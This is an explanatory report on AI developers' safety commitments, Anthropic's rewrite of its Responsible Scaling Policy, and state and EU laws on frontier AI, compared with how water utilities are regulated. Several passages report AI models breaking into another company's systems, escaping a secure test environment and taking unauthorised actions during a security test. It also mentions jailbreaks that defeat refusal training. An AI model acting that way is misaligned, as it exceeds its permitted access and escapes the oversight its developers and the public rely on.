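# What happens when AI developers say their safety commitments cannot be met

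## AI safety commitments and how utilities are regulated

A safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to test for, limit or guard against a serious risk from its AI models. The leading developers have made such promises since 2023, mostly voluntarily and often about models they had not yet built. Some developers now say they cannot fully keep their promises.

In a hypothetical case, a company promises not to release a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon until it has safeguards that a determined user cannot get around. Two years later, its tests suggest that its newest model has that ability. Its engineers have tried several kinds of filter, but outside testers have beaten each one, and the company announces that nobody knows how to build the safeguards it promised. The company may be right, or it may be influenced by the large amount of money it could make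 under an easier promise, and outsiders have little evidence for telling which. A somewhat similar case arose in February 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its commitments partly because one company alone might find it impossible to build the safeguards for more capable future models (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer makes an infeasibility claim when it says it cannot meet a commitment at all, in time, at bearable cost, or unless others do the same. Water and electricity regulators have heard such claims for decades from firms that know their own business better than officials do, so the regulators' record is worth studying before governments write similar rules for AI. The comparison is limited because water companies have captive customers and a mature technology, while AI developers have rivals and a technology that changes within months.

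### What developers promise

The promises concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Sixteen companies adopted that definition at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, in a text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Because the definition is relative, a model stops being a frontier model once better ones appear, even though it can do as much harm as before. Most developers have avoided this problem by tying their promises to what a model can do.

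AI developers set out their safety commitments in published documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and so require new safeguards. Nearly all include measures to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its protections.

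An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard. If a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place or work must stop. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gives the example of a malicious person who has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that causes a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

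In the example, a developer that finds these safeguards infeasible should not release the model, or even keep a copy, until it can put them in place. This probably means pausing development as the threshold comes near. A company that has made this promise must therefore wait if it cannot build the safeguards. If it claims they are infeasible and wants to carry on, it is in practice asking to be released from that obligation.

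Both halves of the promise are hard to measure. Nobody can run the ideal test of the capability, in which novices would try to make and release a real weapon with the model's help. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model has reached it. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests it can run. It says it can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that the results don't show the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models tend to appear before studies of that length finish.

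Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have repeatedly found patterns of dialogue, or "jailbreaks", that defeat the training. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, getting a model to refuse reliably while still answering ordinary requests is an open problem, with no guarantee of when it will be solved. A company could therefore make an if-then commitment in good faith without knowing whether it would ever be able to provide the safeguards it promised.

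### From voluntary promises to law

The first large set of commitments came in July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed, among other things, to have models tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The signatories said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same issues came into force.

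In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the sixteen companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. But the White House had set up no way of monitoring the promises, so no official body could say whether the eleven companies had acted without disclosing it or had done nothing.

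Anthropic published the first safety framework on September 19, 2023, and built it around if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Under the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. When METR counted in December 2025, three of the twelve published frameworks had no conditions for halting deployment, and four had none for halting development, the hardest part of the Seoul promise.

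In February 2025, the commentator Wildeford argued in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments are an ordinary route to regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before governments made them compulsory, and the trial period showed which rules would work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts how AI developers' safety frameworks likewise became a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union. The adoption is partial. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish but lets them define the thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed further legislation that would require risk assessments, outside auditing and evaluators working inside the companies.

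### How a utility is regulated

A water company is a natural monopoly. One network can serve a town more cheaply than two, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would add a great deal of cost and very little water. Customers have nowhere else to go, and an unregulated company could raise its prices or let its pipes decay and lose almost no business. Some governments own the utility for this reason. Others leave it in private hands and appoint a regulator to impose the discipline that competition would impose elsewhere. England and Wales have worked this way since the government privatised the industry in 1989, with Ofwat as the economic regulator. (In 2025 the UK government announced that it would replace Ofwat with a new body.)

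The regulator's power over the company begins with a licence, a legal permission to run the network in a given area on stated conditions. If the company breaks a condition, the regulator can order it to comply or fine it, and as a last resort a court can put an administrator in charge. A promise in a licence is therefore binding, and someone outside the company can enforce it, which was not true of most AI safety commitments when they were first made.

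Every five years Ofwat also makes a price control, a decision on what each company may charge and what it must deliver for the money. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary Report*, from a review of the whole sector in 2025, sets out the preparation. Governments give Ofwat their priorities, companies draft investment plans for the environmental regulators to scrutinise, and each company then submits a business plan to Ofwat. Ofwat works out how much revenue an efficient company would need. In simplified form:

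allowed revenue = efficient running costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose efficient running costs are £60 million a year, depreciation is £20 million, and investors have £500 million in the business, on which Ofwat allows a 4% return, or another £20 million. The company may then collect £100 million a year. If it runs the network for £55 million, it gains £5 million, though in practice it must share some of this with customers. The economist Stephen Littlechild recommended a price cap for British Telecom in 1983 partly because of this incentive. Regulators in the United States had traditionally let a utility recover its actual costs plus a fair return, which gave the utility little to gain from becoming more efficient.

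The cap also rewards harmful savings. The company can save its £5 million by buying better pumps or by leaving leaks unrepaired, and shareholders gain as much either way. Neglected pipes may take years to fail. A company that charges the same for worse service has in effect raised its price, which the cap was meant to prevent. Regulators who limit prices therefore also have to define the service customers should get.

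They do so with performance targets, which are measured levels of service or safety that a firm must reach by a set date. Water companies have targets for problems such as leakage, supply interruptions and pollution incidents. Ofwat has tied money to service in various ways, and since its 2014 price review it has attached payments and penalties to many individual targets. In the example above, neglecting the leaks stops being profitable once the company expects the extra leakage to bring more than £5 million in penalties.

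An AI developer can release a model sooner by shortening its testing, much as a utility under a price cap can save money by cutting service quality, even though no regulator caps the developer's prices. Wildeford points out that firms that neglect safety move faster and spend less than those that do not. Customers can see a model's release date and abilities much more easily than the quality of its safeguards. A safety commitment therefore acts like a utility's performance target, protecting the part of the product that competition would otherwise weaken.

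A water company that thinks its price control is too harsh can require Ofwat to refer the decision to the Competition and Markets Authority, which decides it afresh. Five companies did so after the 2024 review. In energy, a company or a consumer body can appeal to the same authority against particular errors in a price control. In the United States, state commissions usually set the prices and courts hear the appeals. A firm that says it cannot meet its requirements can therefore take that claim to a second body, but must support it with evidence that the body will examine.

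The Independent Water Commission found that the planning system for water companies is "plainly not working". Companies prepare nine separate plans and must have regard to eighteen more. The Commission's estimate that this planning costs the industry £250 million per cycle comes from the companies' trade body, which has an interest in lighter planning. The Commission also heard that regulators have a poor grasp of whether the measures they require are worth the money. This criticism is harder to discount because it came partly from discussions with the environmental regulators themselves.

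### Where the two problems meet

The central difficulty in both fields is that the firm knows more than the regulator about what is possible and what it would cost. A water regulator at least has decades of data on pipes and pumps, and can compare one company with another. Outsiders know much less about frontier models, especially before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported a warning from more than two dozen sources that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. The public could not examine the models that prompted this warning. When OpenAI halted a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but had to guess what the company meant by a model "staying in scope". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI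 has halted roll out*, Barez added that such choices should not rest on a company's voluntary process alone.

The public also depends on the utility. A regulator cannot close a town's only water company, and both sides know it, so a threat of closure, the harshest penalty, is hard to believe. The public depends less on any one AI developer, because customers can switch, but governments have other reasons to hesitate before ordering a halt. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, given its benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. A government that agrees with him will find it hard to threaten a halt.

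A rule changes little if nobody expects it to be enforced. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but had dropped the pledge by February 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford complains that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, with few or no immediate consequences. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever carry out its promise to pause, which also had an escape clause for when competitors did not match its safeguards.

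Voluntary promises have still had some effect. Anthropic says its framework pushed it to build better filters against weapons advice, which it switched on in May 2025. That is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and some other developers have added similar ones. Anthropic also found these safeguards affordable, so they show only that a promise can speed up work a company is able and fairly willing to do. When a promise is expensive to keep, it matters more who can change the terms. A water company has to persuade Ofwat or an appeal body, while Anthropic can amend its own framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of that framework from 2026 alone, most of them minor revisions. That year, the water companies were still working to targets set for 2025 to 2030.

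## What developers have said they cannot do

Companies that fall short of a safety commitment rarely explain why. Anthropic is the main exception. It publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes and usually gives its reasons. As a result, much of the public record of AI developers saying they cannot meet a commitment comes from Anthropic. Its competitors may have had the same difficulties and disclosed less.

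The early claims were minor. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four times it had not followed the policy exactly. It had promised to test its models every three months, and one round of tests finished three days late. The new version of the policy allowed six months, because Anthropic thought the shorter interval led to rushed work. The company had also promised to build a safety margin into its tests, so that a model that passed could go through about six times more scaling (training with more computing power or better methods) before it might become dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it could not make such precise predictions with its techniques, and replaced the figure with informal estimates.

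None of this looks like evasion, because three days is trivial and a margin that nobody can measure gives no protection. But Anthropic alone judged its own difficulties, both in these cases and in February 2026, when it gave up the policy's central promise.

### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, the highest it has put into practice, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because they were for models several generations away. In 2023 it already expected that a company acting alone might find some of the later safeguards impossible, such as making a model robust against misuse by hostile states. It hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would alarm other companies and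 governments into acting together.

That plan depended on knowing when a model had reached a threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic reported that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models came close, and the company could not establish whether they had crossed one. It put the safeguards in place as a precaution, but because it was unsure they were required, it had a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

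Anthropic also had difficulty with a threshold outside biology, the ability to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Two weeks before the rewrite, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this work, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on judgments more subjective than it would like.

Rewriting the threshold has not solved the problem. Version 3.0 replaced the junior researcher standard with one based on whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and doubling productivity would not necessarily double progress. In April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would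 bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Within months, Anthropic also had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

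Anthropic's second reason was that governments had not acted. It wrote that policymakers had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the US federal level. By itself, this is an odd reason to call a commitment infeasible, because a company can build a filter whether or not Congress passes a law. It matters because Anthropic's third reason was that some of the higher safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action.

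The third reason is the only one that concerns whether anyone could build the safeguards, and Anthropic offered little evidence for it. Anthropic had never defined most of the higher levels, so it was predicting that it might not meet standards it had not yet written. Its only example was a judgment by the research institute RAND that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends security roughly one level lower on RAND's scale, even for Anthropic's most dangerous category of model. RAND's judgment therefore does not show that the recommended level cannot be achieved.

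Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for this, since outsiders would have found loosened definitions much harder to notice than an openly weakened commitment.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

| Subject | Up to version 2.2 | From version 3.0 |
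|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A public commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No general commitment; Anthropic must delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors |
| ASL-3 protections | In force since May 2025 | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
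| Automated AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, due once a model could replace a junior researcher | A similar recommendation to the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Risk Reports | None | One every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that do not bind the company |

In the rewrite, Anthropic kept all the safeguards then in use but withdrew promises about what it would do when its models became more dangerous. It offered more information in place of those promises.

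A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic offers to the public, and any model it uses only internally that poses significant extra risks. The company must describe the dangers and the safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose the same danger, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report. In that case, the company must also disclose how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation.

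The policy requires outside review of a report only if the report covers a model powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. It did begin trial reviews before the policy required any, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

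The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable. They include keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and misconduct. By April 2026 the company had met two of its goals, which were to launch a set of unconventional research projects on security and to write an internal report on data retention. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. It has also undertaken to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it cannot reach it, which addresses the right temptation but is less firm than a regulator would want.

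### Promises that depend on rivals

The old commitment to pause always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through two versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. The October 2024 version was much broader. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

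Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if a competitor behaved worse. Under Version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to do more in certain circumstances. It will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will also delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

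Neither duty is likely to constrain Anthropic while the race is close. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. The other duty depends on everyone else being careful, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. A third clause is more useful in practice. If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay anything in the meantime.

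Other developers' frameworks already took competitors into account. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if it confirmed that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's old escape clause did not include that last requirement. In February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. Meta's framework of the same month tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which could exempt a model that added nothing to what competitors already offered.

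### The dispute over the pause commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it on the day it appeared. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made commitments it could not later drop, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

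Karnofsky's main argument is about how to choose a target. Anthropic had derived its commitments by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether its teams could do it. This worked for the filters against weapons advice. The target was hard but turned out to be achievable, and it pushed many departments with other priorities to cooperate. The approach failed for the next levels. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models against state attackers by then without pausing for what might be years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have much the same effect.

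He adds that an unreachable target biases the measurement. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, its staff had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He expects more candid Risk Reports now that a bad finding no longer forces the company to stop. He may be right about the incentive, but removing the requirement to stop isn't the only way to deal with it. Another is to have someone outside the company take the measurements, as a regulator would probably want if a water company made the same argument.

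Karnofsky also doubts that a unilateral pause would have persuaded anyone. He thinks it would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he has little confidence that anyone can define in advance when one would be justified.

Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity on the website of the research organisation GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They consider three options for Anthropic. The company could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints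 is better than a commitment that nobody will follow.

They still have substantial reservations. Anthropic's own reasoning implies that only regulation can solve the problem, but they judged that it had done less to get regulation than that reasoning calls for. They think it could have promised more that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They add that the new reports still leave Anthropic "grading its own homework", and that other developers may follow it in weakening their promises without publishing anything extra.

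The critics' complaint is mostly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. The best evidence is a written exchange in which someone criticised the original policy for not making clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment to pause, and suggested that the critic had not read the document. After version 3.0 came out, he maintained that he had only been describing where the lines were, and had not said that Anthropic would never move them.

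Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not make their systems robust against state-backed hackers, a standard Anthropic later decided it could not promise to meet. His recollections of private conversations are weaker evidence than the exchange with Hubinger, but Karnofsky's admission about the impression Anthropic gave makes them easier to believe.

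Habryka and Mowshowitz argue that a company can be right to abandon a commitment and still owe something for having made it. Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable", and Mowshowitz is glad that the company announced the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But people had decided whether to work for Anthropic, or how far to support it, partly based on what its staff told them.

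Mowshowitz also notes that Version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to be the first to cross a threshold. The old escape clause, in its later form, applied when a competitor had crossed first or was about to, so that Anthropic's contribution to the danger would be small. The new conditions are much easier for Anthropic to satisfy, so the argument that the old promise was always conditional is only partly right.

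### What developers have since managed to do

Some measures that looked doubtful have proved feasible, including the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic adopted in May 2025. But that same month Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees or others with access who have the skill to steal a model. It argued that such people added little to the risk from the models in question. Karnofsky says the ASL-3 security standard could be read in two ways, one achievable but unambitious and the other ambitious but not reasonably achievable. A firm can always make a target feasible by reading it generously, so anyone reporting that a firm met its target should specify the reading used.

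In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. In August, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Smaller runs continued. In September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents escaped from a secure test environment, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

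Anthropic had incidents of its own in July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The company then stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November it went further, without a prompting incident, and delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

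These decisions count against any claim that a leading developer cannot realistically stop. Two competitors, both reportedly preparing to go public, halted important work within weeks of each other. The November delay is the stronger evidence because Anthropic chose it without a recent embarrassment prompting it. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its significant disadvantage. It is debatable whether six weeks is enough. Amodei calls it very substantial in so close a race, but it is far shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the higher safeguards might take.

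The pauses were also voluntary, and the companies chose when to start, what to exempt and when to resume. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this gives outsiders no commitment to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions".

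In February, Anthropic gave a lack of interest in measures for slowing AI development as a reason for rewriting its policy. By the time of the pauses, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. A developer's claim that it cannot meet a commitment because others are unwilling to act can go out of date within months, so it needs a review date.

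### Five kinds of claim

Developers' infeasibility claims fall into five kinds. A single announcement may contain several of them, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

| Claim | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Technically impossible | Security that stops the most capable state attackers | New methods, or help from national security agencies |
| Not possible in time | Protecting models against state attackers within about two years | A later deadline, or slower development |
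| Too costly | Pausing for years while competitors continue | The firm's willingness to lose ground, or compensation for doing so |
| Impossible to measure | The sixfold safety margin, or the threshold for automated AI research | Better tests, or a trigger that is easier to observe |
| Impossible or pointless unless rivals do it too | Keeping the overall risk low while others release unprotected models | A rule or agreement that covers every leading developer |

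A developer that makes an if-then commitment has promised to wait until the required safeguards are ready, so a lack of time does not by itself make the promise impossible to keep. When Karnofsky says that the higher safeguards were out of reach within two years without a pause, this amounts to saying that the drawbacks of pausing would be too great. That may be true, but the evidence for it would concern money, market position and the loss of influence over safety, which are not questions engineers can settle.

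Difficulty measuring a model's capabilities does not make a safeguard infeasible. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold that required them. Doubt about a threshold justifies relief from a commitment only when the safeguard is so burdensome that acting on a false alarm would do real harm.

Claims about rivals combine two complaints. One is that a company cannot build a safeguard without help, for instance from intelligence agencies that know how state hackers work. The other is that the company could build the safeguard, but acting alone would leave the world no safer because careless competitors would take the lead. Anthropic relied on both. The second depends on a prediction about how competitors will behave, and when Anthropic published version 3.0 it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not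 yet arisen".

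## What the law can enforce today

In February 2026, Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop its promise to pause, even though a California law on safety frameworks had taken effect the month before. That law, a similar one in New York and the EU's AI Act make some safety commitments binding. The state laws mostly enforce promises that developers write themselves and can later revise. The EU can go further because the AI Act itself sets duties that companies cannot change.

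### California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter and broader bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a working group for another approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the group's report. Staff of the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

*California SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on large developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A small company with a dangerous model could therefore be exempt from those duties. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

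California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so one company might promise outside testing of every model and another only of its largest, and both would comply as long as they did what they wrote.

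The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing its risk assessments and what it did to follow its framework. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state Attorney General enforces these rules and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

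The law in effect lets each developer choose its own safety commitments and fines it only for breaking them, which gives developers a reason to choose easy ones. The arrangement does suit a state that knows much less than the developers about what is achievable, since technical standards written by officials could easily be wrong or go out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

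### Amending instead of complying

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. If the change is a "material modification", the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making the change, so the public may get no advance notice. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The statute does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgment about whether it has to explain a change.

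Suppose a developer's framework bars it from releasing a certain kind of model until outside testers have tried for a month to get past the model's filters and failed. On March 1, the testers are still getting past them. Releasing the model then would break the law. But if the developer amends the framework on March 2 to require only that the filters stop most attempts, it can apparently release the model on March 3. It has until April 1 to publish the new text and its reasons for the change.

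Section 22757.12 of SB 53 contains no waiver for infeasible commitments. It doesn't need one, because a developer in California only has to explain publicly why it changed a commitment, whereas a water company would have to persuade Ofwat. Anthropic would probably have complied with SB 53 if it had made its February changes to a framework covered by the law and published the same reasons.

The law still prohibits a developer from keeping a promise on its website while quietly ignoring it, or from claiming safeguards that it has not built. The developer's report on the new model must describe the steps it took under the framework, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a change. The law also protects employees who report violations. A developer must amend its framework before doing what the amendment would permit, because nothing in section 22757.12 lets it excuse a breach by rewriting the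 framework afterwards.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI's safety framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project had already argued that if the framework's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

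The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. As of early December, ten months later, no investigation or penalty seems to have been reported, so the allegation remains unproven.

The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on the framework's wording. A vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one, and a prosecutor would have to show that the stricter reading is correct. SB 53's good-faith exception would not help a developer that lost this argument, because it covers misleading statements, not the duty to follow the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

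In a more serious event that July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Neither the disclosure rules nor the enforcement rules applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 treats the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and has since asked California for a tougher law. In an August letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, several state attorneys general faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

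### New York's RAISE Act

New York cannot yet enforce its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report safety incidents.

The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The act now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, instead of defining them by computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The state Attorney General can now seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers will probably be able to amend their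 frameworks much as they can in California.

New York, however, has created an office that will be able to write rules under its act. The office is in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. If they are broad enough, the office could define what counts as a material change or require notice before a developer weakens a safeguard. That would close part of the gap that California's law leaves, without another vote in the legislature, but the office would first need staff who can tell a serious justification from a weak one.

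Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law as well, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Every provider has to document its models. Providers of the most capable ones must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. (The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but those are a separate set of rules.)

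Most leading developers have chosen to show compliance through a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed in 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable, and agrees not to proceed with a model that fails them. It can update the framework, but it must record how and why it did so and give the Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days. A company that does not sign the Code must show in some other adequate way that it meets its duties.

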